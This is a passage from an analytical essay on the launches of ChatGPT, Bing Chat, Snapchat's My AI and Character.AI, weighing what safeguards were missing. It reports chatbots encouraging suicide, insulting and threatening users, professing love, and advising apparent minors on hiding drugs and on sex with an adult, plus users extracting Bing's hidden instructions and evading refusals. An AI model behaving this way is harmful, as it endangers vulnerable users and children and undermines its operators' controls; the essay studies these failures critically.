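The filter was thus best at catching erotica, probably the least dangerous item on the list. Self-harm appeared in 0.04 per cent of the customer prompts the team sampled, or one in 2,500. If ChatGPT's first million users each sent ten messages a day, and self-harm came up at the same rate, 4,000 messages a day would have involved it. A filter that caught four fifths of those would have missed 800.

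The definition of the self-harm category matters more than the score because it covers only text that describes self-harm graphically or supports it. A filter could therefore work as designed and still let through a message from someone who writes that their family would be better off without them.

Markov and colleagues had also not rigorously tested the filter on languages other than English, which made up only about 5 per cent of its training samples. A few hours after launch, users in Japan became the first to overload ChatGPT's servers.

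One experiment in the paper gives good support to OpenAI's claim that some safeguards need data from real use. Filters trained only on public and artificial text did badly at recognising self-harm in customers' messages, scoring 0.09, or 0.30 when adapted to unlabelled customer data. After the team added 60,000 labelled samples from customers, the score rose to 0.62. But those customers were using OpenAI's models before ChatGPT existed, so the team got its data without a release to the general public.

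### What was missing on the first day

OpenAI was frank about ChatGPT's faults. In its announcement, it warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and admitted that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior". It also said it expected its content filter to miss some unsafe content. In notices in the chat window, OpenAI repeated the main warnings, added that ChatGPT was not meant to give advice, and asked people not to enter sensitive information. Altman later tweeted that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now".

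These warnings were accurate, but they left users to check the answers. A warning about errors is much more useful to a programmer, who can run the code, than to someone asking about chest pain, who cannot judge the answer.

| Safeguard | Position on 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Age assurance | The terms of use set a minimum age, but OpenAI did not verify it |
| Parental controls | None |
| System card (a published report on a model's risks and tests) | None for ChatGPT |
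| Protocol for users in crisis | None published |
| Safeguards for long conversations | None published |
| Outside testing | Some took place, but OpenAI did not publish the results with the launch |

The launch announcement set an age limit only for a feedback contest, whose entrants had to be at least 18 and could win up to $500 in credits. Four months later, Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT's lack of an age check.

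OpenAI may have had safeguards that its launch announcement left out. The announcement did not mention outside testing, for example, yet Leike told Heaven that external groups had tried to break the model, and that trusted users had tried it early and given feedback. There may also have been unpublished instructions about suicidal users, and RLHF may have taught the model to suggest a helpline because raters approved of that response. But without a published protocol, nobody outside the company could check whether the model did so reliably.

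The missing system card is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had published one for DALL·E 2 in April 2022. Writing one for ChatGPT would have taken some weeks and required no new science. Schools and doctors could have used it to learn what the company had tested, though it would not have protected users directly.

The lack of safeguards for long conversations mattered less in 2022 than later. The first ChatGPT could process only about 3,000 words of a conversation at a time and carried nothing over from one chat to the next. These limits made it harder for users to sustain a relationship with the chatbot for months, though OpenAI had not designed them as safeguards.

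### "Already safe enough"

OpenAI's staff defended the launch by saying that ChatGPT was not really new. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that GPT-3.5 had been in use and that "we know that it's already safe enough". Leike said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Murati said in an Associated Press interview, which SecurityWeek republished, that customers' experience had given the company "high confidence in the limitations of the model".

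The defence works well for harms that depend on what the model can write. If a spammer could already buy text from GPT-3.5, ChatGPT only made spam cheaper and easier to produce. The defence also weakens the case for delay, since any developer could have put a similar chat window on the same model. Schulman said that "limited evaluations" before launch had found ChatGPT somewhat more factual and safer than other models, and that this was the standard the team had set.

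That standard compares ChatGPT with products that had different users. Developers mostly used the earlier models for writing. In the sample that Ouyang and colleagues used for their rankings, 46 per cent of prompts asked for a piece of text and only 8 per cent were chat. A developer who built a product on the model could also add filters and decide who had access. Most ChatGPT users had no such developer between them and the model, and a year of experience with copywriting tools was weak evidence about what would happen when teenagers used a chatbot late at night.

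Free access and an easy interface also increased the likely harm. Schulman acknowledged that the models' raw abilities did not differ much and that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". In WNYC's *What ChatGPT Says About Our Future with AI*, Roose likewise attributed its success to a simple chat window. A few thousand developers would not notice a fault that affects one conversation in a million, but it would occur daily among millions of users. Agarwal conceded that ChatGPT's popularity had made known problems "really bubble up and become critical".

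Most importantly, the conversational form can do harm on its own. ELIZA had almost no ability, yet people confided in it because it answered in turn and seemed to listen. Checking that ChatGPT was no more capable than GPT-3.5 could not have detected that risk, so OpenAI needed to test how people and the chatbot interacted in conversation.

Agarwal described how OpenAI staff reviewed the worst examples from the first weeks and updated the model's training data to include tricks that had evaded its refusals. Leike said some examples had gone viral on Twitter and others came from people who contacted the company privately. This approach works well for finding faults that users enjoy exposing, but poorly for finding users who are becoming dependent on the chatbot, because they have no reason to complain.

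### The warnings OpenAI already had

In December 2021, a year before the launch, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a taxonomy of 21 risks from language models. It covered biased and toxic text, leaks of private information, false or dangerous advice, and malicious use. One group of risks concerned conversation, where people who think of a program as human-like may rely on it too much, tell it private things and become easier to manipulate.

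OpenAI's researchers knew this taxonomy. Ouyang and colleagues recommended it in March 2022 to readers who wanted a thorough review of the harms. Schulman, Leike and Agarwal were among those colleagues, and all three later explained the launch to the journalist Will Douglas Heaven. The company therefore can't claim that nobody had described such risks, but the taxonomy did not estimate how many users would be harmed.

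Some warnings were specific enough to act on. In October 2020 Nabla, a French health technology company, tested GPT-3 as a medical chatbot. When a pretend patient asked whether he should kill himself, it replied, "I think you should." Any tester could have repeated that exchange with ChatGPT in several languages and reported the results. OpenAI had already built a self-harm filter, so a published crisis protocol would have been a modest further step.

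The warnings about dependence were vaguer. They described the mechanism, as Weizenbaum had, but didn't tell engineers how much use would be harmful. The two founders who spent their days talking to the prototype may have been an early sign of dependence, or they may simply have been working. The team later saw its testers' daily use as evidence of lasting appeal. There were only 50 testers, and a product manager was already emailing them every day, so asking about the effects of such heavy use would have taken almost no effort.

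Cheating at school was the easiest problem to foresee. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had listed fraudulent academic essays among the likely misuses. OpenAI nevertheless released ChatGPT without notice near the end of an American school term, and New York City's schools were among those that banned it within weeks. OpenAI could have warned schools in advance, or launched in the summer holidays, without any new technology.

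## Assistants held back by Google and Anthropic, and Microsoft's Bing Chat

When OpenAI's executives worried in November 2022 that a rival might launch a chatbot first, at least two rivals already had a working one and had decided to wait before releasing it. Google's was well over a year old, and Anthropic had finished its own that summer.

### LaMDA at Google

Google's chatbot was called LaMDA, short for Language Models for Dialog Applications. By early 2021 two of its creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, were pressing the company to release a chatbot, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Management stalled, and both men left.

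In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) explain that the model wrote several possible replies to each message, a classifier removed those it scored as unsafe, and the system ranked the rest by quality. The model could also look things up with a search engine, a calculator and a translator. Enlarging the model improved its conversation much more than its safety and accuracy. Training it on conversations labelled by paid workers improved both safety and accuracy, though LaMDA still scored below people on each.

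The classifier needed only a small amount of labelled data, and Google collected it without releasing LaMDA to the public. This supports the regret argument's premise that developers could build safeguards before release, at least for filters that judge single replies.

Google also had a warning that people could become attached to chatbots. In summer 2022 it dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had published his conversations with LaMDA and believed it was sentient. Fortune (2023) quotes him urging Google to care for LaMDA as it would a "sweet kid". One case doesn't show how common such a reaction would be, but Lemoine had worked on the system and still responded much as ELIZA's users had.

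That August, Google offered a limited trial through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* reports that small groups of American Android users could try three guided demonstrations. One described an imaginary place, another broke a goal into tasks, and the third talked only about dogs. Google said this version of LaMDA had "undergone key safety improvements" (*Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI*, 2022), but warned that it might still produce inaccurate or inappropriate content.

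Restricting a chatbot to one topic is an effective safeguard, but it also limits what a company can learn. Few people will confide in a chatbot that talks only about dogs, so Google could not have learned much from the trial about users who become dependent on a chatbot or are in crisis.

After ChatGPT appeared, an employee asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reports. Others suspected that Google was protecting its search engine. Asked about this in Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*, Demis Hassabis answered that "it's about being responsible". Google kept a working chatbot from general release for well over a year, probably from mixed motives.

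Google then hurried to announce Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for it contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. By March, employees were questioning the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about his plans after what Mollman (2023) calls a "demoralizing" demonstration. Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

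The extra time had not stopped Google's chatbot from stating falsehoods. Keeping chatbots in the laboratory until they were reliably accurate would therefore have meant a much longer delay than Google's. The fall in Alphabet's shares followed a rushed announcement, so it can't be attributed to the delay alone. Google's larger loss from waiting was probably the market. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft's AI business, has said that "LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT" and that nobody could catch OpenAI once its product took off, according to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*.

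### Claude at Anthropic

Anthropic had roughly 50 employees when it finished training Claude in summer 2022. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei decided against releasing the chatbot and continued testing it internally. He feared setting off a race to build larger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, he said a race might "not give us enough time to build these systems safely".

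So Amodei was mainly worried about how other companies would respond. His decision is weaker evidence that anyone at Anthropic foresaw harm to Claude's own users, and the regret argument is mostly about that kind of harm.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Amodei concluded that the race had started without him. Anthropic then tested Claude with a few partner companies and published a training method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. It released Claude to businesses in March 2023 and opened a public website that July.

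Amodei calls the decision to wait "very commercially expensive" and thinks Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". Perrigo puts the likely cost in the billions of dollars. But Anthropic survived. By mid-2024 it had raised more than $7 billion, and its Claude 3 was, by some measures, the most capable public model when it came out that March. Many people who work on AI safety also trusted Anthropic more because it had waited. This is only one case, though, and people would be less likely to remember a laboratory that waited and went bankrupt.

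Amodei told Perrigo that holding Claude back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". "Probably the world gained a few months," Amodei says. Three or four months is about the most it could have gained, since that is how long Claude existed before ChatGPT. It is also unclear what anyone outside the industry did with the time. Schools and regulators could not prepare for a product they had never heard of, and Perrigo notes that ChatGPT's release alerted regulators to the dangers that had worried Amodei.

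### Microsoft's second attempt

Microsoft had already released a chatbot that went wrong in March 2016, when it put Tay on Twitter and the bot soon began using racial slurs and calling feminism a "cancer". The company took Tay down in less than 24 hours, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). Fortune (2023) reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later called the episode a catalyst for the company's efforts to avoid similar mistakes. Meta's Galactica, which lasted three days in November 2022, produced a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

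Those withdrawals show how quickly a company can reverse the release of a hosted chatbot when little depends on it. Microsoft had much more at stake when it opened Bing Chat on 7 February 2023. It had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and saw a chance to take search traffic from Google.

Bing Chat had more safeguards than ChatGPT did on its first day. Microsoft admitted people from a waiting list, and Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for India* lists the other measures. Microsoft staff began testing GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the product, in late summer 2022, and experts then ran several rounds of red teaming on Bing Chat itself. Classifiers checked searches, users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Hidden instructions, which Microsoft calls a metaprompt, guided the model's behavior, and the chatbot cited web pages so that users could check its replies.

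Microsoft's launch demonstration of Bing Chat included invented financial figures, which led Willison to ask, "Did no-one think to fact check the examples in advance?" Within days, students had tricked the chatbot into printing its hidden instructions, and it told one of them, Marvin von Hagen, that it could expose his personal information. In an NPR report that GBH republished, Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press describes a conversation in which the chatbot called him short and ugly and compared him to Hitler. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a long exchange in which Bing Chat called itself Sydney, said it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife. When he changed the subject to buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

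### Why long conversations went wrong

After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that the trouble arose in conversations of 15 or more questions. Microsoft explained that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the messages it received.

Both explanations fit how language models work. A model writes each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After one hostile or lovesick answer, another in the same style becomes more likely. As the conversation grows, the hidden instructions also make up a smaller share of the text.

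A calculation shows why limiting the length of each conversation helps. Suppose each reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning hostile, and a conversation that has turned hostile stays that way. A 50-turn conversation will contain about 1.25 hostile replies on average, while ten five-turn conversations will contain about 0.15 in total. Splitting up the same amount of use therefore removes nearly 90 per cent of the hostile replies.

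On 17 February, ten days after launch, Microsoft capped Bing Chat at five turns a conversation and 50 a day. It said that only about 1 per cent of conversations ran to 50 messages or more, so the cap inconvenienced few people, though some complained loudly. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes the complaints and the first increase, to six turns a conversation and 60 a day, within a week.

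| When | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| Early March | 10 | 120 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| June | 30 | 300 |

The later figures come from Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat’s restrictive turn limits*, Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Microsoft also added a counter showing users how many turns they had left. On 4 May, it dropped the waiting list and announced that users would be able to keep their chat history (Microsoft, 2023).

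By late March, the cap on turns was already above the length at which Microsoft had found the problem. The company had said it would limit turns until it could improve the system. It may well have made those improvements by then, but outsiders had no way to check.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, told NPR that the company did not regret the release. He called the bad conversations "literally a handful of examples" among the million people testing the chatbot by then, and said a company has to test with customers to find such cases. Microsoft made the same claim in its post about the first week, saying that the work "can't be done solely in the lab".

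He was partly right. Microsoft had not expected people to use a search engine for company or entertainment, and its testers were measuring other things, such as harmful content, unsupported claims and attempts to get round the rules. Another six months of the same tests might have found nothing. But anyone who thought of testing long conversations could have done so cheaply. Google had already paid people to hold 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, each 14 to 30 turns long.

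On the evidence so far, Bing Chat's early failures frightened and embarrassed people but did little lasting damage, and Microsoft contained them in ten days. That makes the episode one of the better examples of iterative deployment. It worked partly because journalists and enthusiasts received the strangest replies and published them.

### The complaints from India

Microsoft had already begun testing a chat feature with customers in India in late 2020, under the code name Sydney, Matsakis reports. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found the same arguing and bullying in that thread as in the February conversations. When the user asked how to give feedback, the chatbot answered, "I am perfect and superior,"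 Bloomberg (2023) reports.

Another user wrote that Microsoft should fix the bot or remove it. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what they were talking about. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, said in February that Sydney had run for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later admitted that his team had missed some cases.

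This considerably weakens Mehdi's defence. Testing with customers had found the fault 11 weeks before launch, but nobody responsible had noticed, so Microsoft launched anyway. Richardson-Merrell failed in the same way in its thalidomide trial, on a much more serious matter.

Microsoft responded in 2023 that Sydney ran on older models. In April 2026, the New Yorker made that account less certain by reporting that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 itself on Bing users in India. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. It remains unclear which model called the user doomed. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft had a direct warning about the product it was about to launch. The warning was less direct if an older model was responsible, but the insults were similar enough to justify a check.

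The New Yorker found that Microsoft also ran the Indian test without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board and against OpenAI's advice. The two companies had set up the board in 2021 to review models before release, and Microsoft has cited the board's review of GPT-4 as an example of the process working. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the incident at the Musk trial in 2026. TechCrunch reports that she did not think the model was very dangerous but wanted good safety processes "we know are being followed reliably".

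Before the February launch, OpenAI gave a second warning, urging Microsoft to slow down because the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate and bizarre replies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. The claim that the problems were foreseeable is therefore much stronger for Bing Chat than for ChatGPT. Microsoft had complaints about its own chatbot and advice from the company that built the model, not just Weizenbaum's 1976 description of a general tendency.

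A far smaller business responded better to the same kind of information. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* (2025) describes how Luke Whiting and Max Ockner built a tarot reader on Instagram using Anthropic's Claude. The bot chatted for free at first, then asked for a few dollars. As thousands of messages came in, the two men saw that some users were close to homelessness, some mentioned harming themselves, and a few were talking to the bot incessantly, so they shut it down. They had recognised distress and dependence from the messages alone, without a research department. But they had very little to lose by closing the bot, and Instagram users who wanted an AI tarot reading could still get one elsewhere.

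### Would someone else have released one anyway?

Competition is the best practical objection to the regret argument, because one company's restraint does little to protect the public if a rival launches anyway. The technology writer M.G. Siegler said in 2023 that if Microsoft restricted Bing Chat, a dozen other chatbots would fill the gap. In *Early Provocative AI Chatbots, Revisited*, written two years later, he finds that they did, and that Bing had faded from the market.

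Siegler was right about 2023, but the objection is weaker for 30 November 2022, the date that matters most, because no company then had a popular general-purpose chatbot on the market. Google and Anthropic were holding theirs back, and Microsoft's depended on OpenAI's model. Meta was less cautious, as Galactica showed, and DeepMind planned a wider release of its chatbot Sparrow in 2023. If OpenAI had waited, another company would probably have launched a chatbot within a year or so, but the wait could still have postponed mass exposure by months, which is as long as most of the missing safeguards needed.

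Holding a product back does not necessarily reassure rivals. Anthropic's restraint could reassure OpenAI's executives only if they knew about it and believed it would last.

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told NPR that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may take so long that "you're going to be undercut by the competition", and that it was unclear where to draw the line. But he thought Microsoft had clearly released Bing Chat irresponsibly.

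His two judgements are compatible because competition affects the launch date much more than the choice of safeguards. Competition is a reasonable excuse for skipping a year of trials, but a poor one for skipping work that takes an afternoon. Microsoft introduced its turn limit ten days after launch, so it could have started with one and loosened it later. It could also have had someone read the Indian complaints, and neither step would have given Google an extra week.

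### What an agreement would have required

Amodei compares his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. The events of 2022 fit an assurance game slightly better, in which each player is willing to hold back as long as it trusts the others to do the same. In a true prisoner's dilemma, Google would have released LaMDA as soon as it worked. Instead, Google and Anthropic waited until another company had launched.

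That situation is more hopeful, because trust can be enough to keep everyone waiting. But everyone has to be included, and one confident newcomer can end the wait. An agreement in 2022 would have had to cover at least OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as the developers who paid to use OpenAI's models and could have built their own chat interfaces. It would also have needed a common standard for when a chatbot was ready and a way to check compliance.

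The Deployment Safety Board is a discouraging precedent for this kind of checking. Microsoft and OpenAI were partners with billions of dollars at stake, yet Microsoft bypassed their joint board. Rivals would have had less reason to comply. In July 2023, leading laboratories formed a joint body called the Frontier Model Forum. The Decoder describes its tasks as safety research and sharing good practice, which are much easier to agree on than release dates.

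American antitrust law was another obstacle. Any company could lawfully wait on its own, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between competitors to keep a product off the market would have been an obvious target. A safety motive might not have been a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The laboratories had more room to share test results or write a common safety standard that each was free to adopt. Agreeing to test long conversations, for example, would have carried much less legal risk than agreeing to launch in 2024. They could also have asked the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

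Voluntary restraint has become more explicitly conditional since then. In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough protections. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios, in 2026 the company promised to delay only when it believes it has a significant lead. The revised rule resembles what Anthropic did in 2022, when it held Claude back while it thought it was ahead and released it once it was not.

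Soon after Bing Chat's launch, the ethics consultant Reid Blackman, quoted by Matsakis, called it "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect great financial sacrifices that the law does not require. A law could have bound every company at once without any antitrust problem. But in November 2022, the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, and no US federal law required companies to test a general-purpose chatbot before releasing it to the public.

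## Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI, two chatbots opened to teenagers

On 27 February 2023, ten days after Microsoft capped the length of Bing Chat's conversations, Snap added a chatbot called My AI to Snapchat, a messaging app open to anyone aged 13 or over. My AI ran on OpenAI's technology and would discuss almost anything. Snap had begun considering such a feature only that January, according to *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), which closed an investigation by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

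### A trial full of teenagers

Snap first offered My AI to subscribers to Snapchat+, a paid service it often uses to test new features, and opened the chatbot to all British users on 19 April. These early users were unusually young. Users aged 13 to 17 made up about 25 per cent of Britain's daily Snapchat+ subscribers in March, and about 35 per cent of My AI's daily users between 1 March and 18 April. In April, the month of the full release, they made up about 13 per cent of My AI's monthly users.

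At launch, Snap told My AI to avoid swearing, violence, sexually explicit material and political opinions. Snap warned users that the chatbot could be "tricked into saying just about anything" and asked them not to tell it secrets or rely on its advice.

Two weeks later, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler told My AI that he was 15 and planning a birthday party, and it advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis. Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, posed as a 13-year-old girl going away with a 31-year-old man. My AI advised her on having sex with him for the first time.

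Both men had stated a child's age, so a better age check would not have prevented these replies. The tests also took little time or money, and anyone preparing a chatbot for an app full of teenagers could have typed similar messages before launch. Snap therefore lacks Microsoft's partial excuse, that harm in long conversations is hard to foresee.

Snap responded in early April, before the full release, by giving My AI each user's age group automatically, so the paid trial did some good. Snap also said that only 0.01 per cent of My AI's replies had broken its rules, most often by repeating a rude word. By June, people had sent My AI more than 10 billion messages. If each received one reply, a million replies would have broken the rules at that rate.

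Other protections took longer.

| Protection | In place |
|---|---|
| Warning not to share secrets or rely on advice | At launch |
| User's age group given to the model automatically | April 2023 |
| Refusal to write school essays | By November 2023 |
| Parents can see whether a teenager uses My AI | By November 2023 |
| Parents can switch My AI off | By February 2024 |

After the full release, My AI appeared at the top of every user's chat list, including those of 13-year-olds. Only paying subscribers could remove it.

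### The Information Commissioner's case

Unlike American federal law, Article 35 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to assess the risks before it starts using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. If the risk would remain high despite the company's protections, Article 36 requires the company to consult the ICO first.

Snap dated its first assessment 24 February 2023, three days before launch. For users aged 13 to 17, Snap rated harm as "probable", its severity as "significant" and the overall risk as "high". It also rated the risk remaining after its protections as "high", and recorded that it accepted this. Snap did not consult the ICO before launch. In March it asked for a meeting, which took place on 20 April, the day after My AI opened to every British user.

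On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice proposing to stop Snap from using British users' data for My AI until the company had produced an adequate assessment. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, described "a worrying failure" to identify the risks to children. Snap replied that My AI had gone through a "robust legal and privacy review process", The Independent reported. The ICO stressed that its findings were provisional (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023).

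The ICO had two especially strong objections. Snap had written that the general risks were "compounded" for teenagers, but its first two assessments listed no extra measures to protect them. Snap had also counted its warning against sharing sensitive information as a protection, then moved the warning from the chat window to a support page without recording why.

Snap submitted a new assessment on 22 November, 47 days after the notice. This time Snap explained its ratings, considered alternative protections and examined the risk that teenagers would rely on My AI for emotional support and become isolated. In May 2024 the ICO found that the assessment met the legal standard and closed the case.

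The ICO also accepted that the "high" rating for teenagers had been a mistake. A senior Snap executive said in a signed statement that the team had judged the remaining risk to be medium. The regulator remarked that nobody had corrected such an important error in four successive versions. The process was poor in any case, because Snap had either launched despite a high risk to children or missed a serious error in its own conclusion.

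The ICO found Snap compliant "as of 22 November 2023", almost nine months after My AI launched. It made no final ruling on the earlier versions of Snap's assessment, including the one made before launch.

This case supports the claim in the regret argument that companies could have done more within a reasonable delay. Snap produced an acceptable assessment less than seven weeks after a regulator threatened to stop the product, although months of experience with real users must have made the work easier.

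The case also shows the limits of the legal duty under Article 35, which requires a company to assess risk and record its reasoning. A company can comply and still release an unsafe chatbot. The ICO declined to endorse several of Snap's conclusions, including its view that people would be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine. The company also grades its own risk and must consult the regulator only if the grade is "high", which gives it a reason to choose "medium" instead.

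A duty to send the assessment to the regulator before launch would have worked better here. An official who read the first version of Snap's assessment could have asked within a day why the company would accept a high risk to 13-year-olds. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) urged companies to deal with such risks before releasing products, but the regulator still had to learn about those products in time.

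### Character.AI's early start

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, about eleven weeks before ChatGPT. Users of this companion service talk to invented characters, historical figures or imitations of celebrities, many of them written by other users. Its founders were Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the two LaMDA engineers who had left Google when it would not release their chatbot.

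Shazeer later said that large companies faced too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. He argued that an AI companion could launch much sooner than an AI doctor, because a doctor must not give false information, whereas making things up is part of entertainment. He wanted to release the technology at once rather than wait five years for someone to solve every problem.

He was right that invented facts do less harm in a story than in a diagnosis, but the main danger of a companion is that users become attached to it. The founders hoped to help lonely people, so they could have foreseen that some users would become attached to the characters. Weizenbaum had seen people confide in ELIZA, which had no personality and was not designed to keep them company.

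Character.AI set a minimum age of 13, or 16 in the European Union, and relied on users to give their real age. A filter blocked sexually explicit replies, and many users petitioned the company to remove it. A line in each chat reminded people that everything the characters said was made up. That reminder helps with confusion about what a chatbot is but does little for users who understand that and are attached anyway.

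### Megan Garcia's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had designed the characters to seem human and hold children's attention, that they had engaged her son in sexual conversations, and that one had posed as a therapist. She blamed these features for his withdrawal from ordinary life and for his death.

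The company denied responsibility. It said that Sewell had edited some of the characters' replies himself and had written the most explicit ones. In transcripts that the New York Times published, a character urged him not to hurt himself when he mentioned suicide, but it stayed in role and did not direct him to sources of help.

The newspaper also reported that when Sewell died, the service had no helpline message for users who wrote about suicide. Character.AI had added one by the time Garcia sued, about two years after the service opened. Nobody can know whether the message would have saved him, but this is one of the clearest cases of a company opening a chatbot without a safeguard it could have had from the first day.

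Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the US Constitution's First Amendment protects its users' right to receive its chatbots' output, as it protects readers of books and players of video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

Conway declined to decide whether chatbots have a right to free speech before hearing evidence, though newspapers often reported this as a ruling that they have none. Her decision does not bind other courts. She let Garcia treat the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The distinction matters for launch safeguards because a missing age check is a design defect whatever the characters say.

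The trial was due to begin in November 2026, but in January of that year the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms or admit liability. No jury considered whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling. Families have brought similar claims against OpenAI.

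State governments have also made allegations. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Character.AI and both founders. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of states, in a notice to the bankruptcy court, alleged that the company had marketed its service as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". Proof that the company knew of the risks would be much better evidence for the regret argument than the settlements, which companies may sign for many reasons.

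### Closing open-ended chat to under-18s

In October 2025, about two weeks after California adopted a law on companion chatbots, Character.AI announced it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18. It first limited these conversations to two hours a day, then shortened the limit until the ban took full effect on 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos and interactive stories. The company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators, and did not concede that the conversations had harmed anyone.

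To enforce the ban, Character.AI combined its own age-estimation software with an outside verification service. Its chief executive at the time said that under-18s made up less than 10 per cent of users. If that was accurate, the company would have lost relatively little of its audience by excluding them from the start. But the figure came mostly from the ages users had given, and some teenagers had surely claimed to be adults.

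The gradual ending was sensible, because suddenly withdrawing a companion can hurt someone who depends on it. For the same reason, releasing a companion is harder to reverse than releasing a search tool, whose users are unlikely to grieve if it disappears.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

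| Period | Average monthly spending on computing |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million |
| 2025 | $10 million |
| January to August 2026 | $7 million |

Character.AI's total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, which was less than its average monthly computing cost. Salaries and benefits added about $2.5 million a month in 2026. By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even after introducing advertisements and switching to cheaper models that other developers had released.

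Lawsuits added to these losses. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company called its legal costs enormous but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The effect of regulation is the hardest to measure. The age restriction probably reduced use, and age checks cost money, but the published figures do not separate either effect from ordinary decline.

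The bankruptcy was therefore not a punishment for launching without enough safeguards, because a perfectly safe Character.AI with the same costs and revenue would also have failed. Consumers have not abandoned such products either. According to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), companion apps earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier.

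### The auction and who pays

Character.AI announced the result of its auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a permanent licence to some of the company's technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court set a hearing for 7 and 8 December to decide whether to approve the sales.

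Together the bids come to about $45 million in cash, if Disney pays entirely in cash. The company had estimated its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. It may have other assets, but people with unpaid claims have reason to doubt they will be paid in full. The company is also seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The new owner could then run the same service without paying for harm the service caused before the sale.

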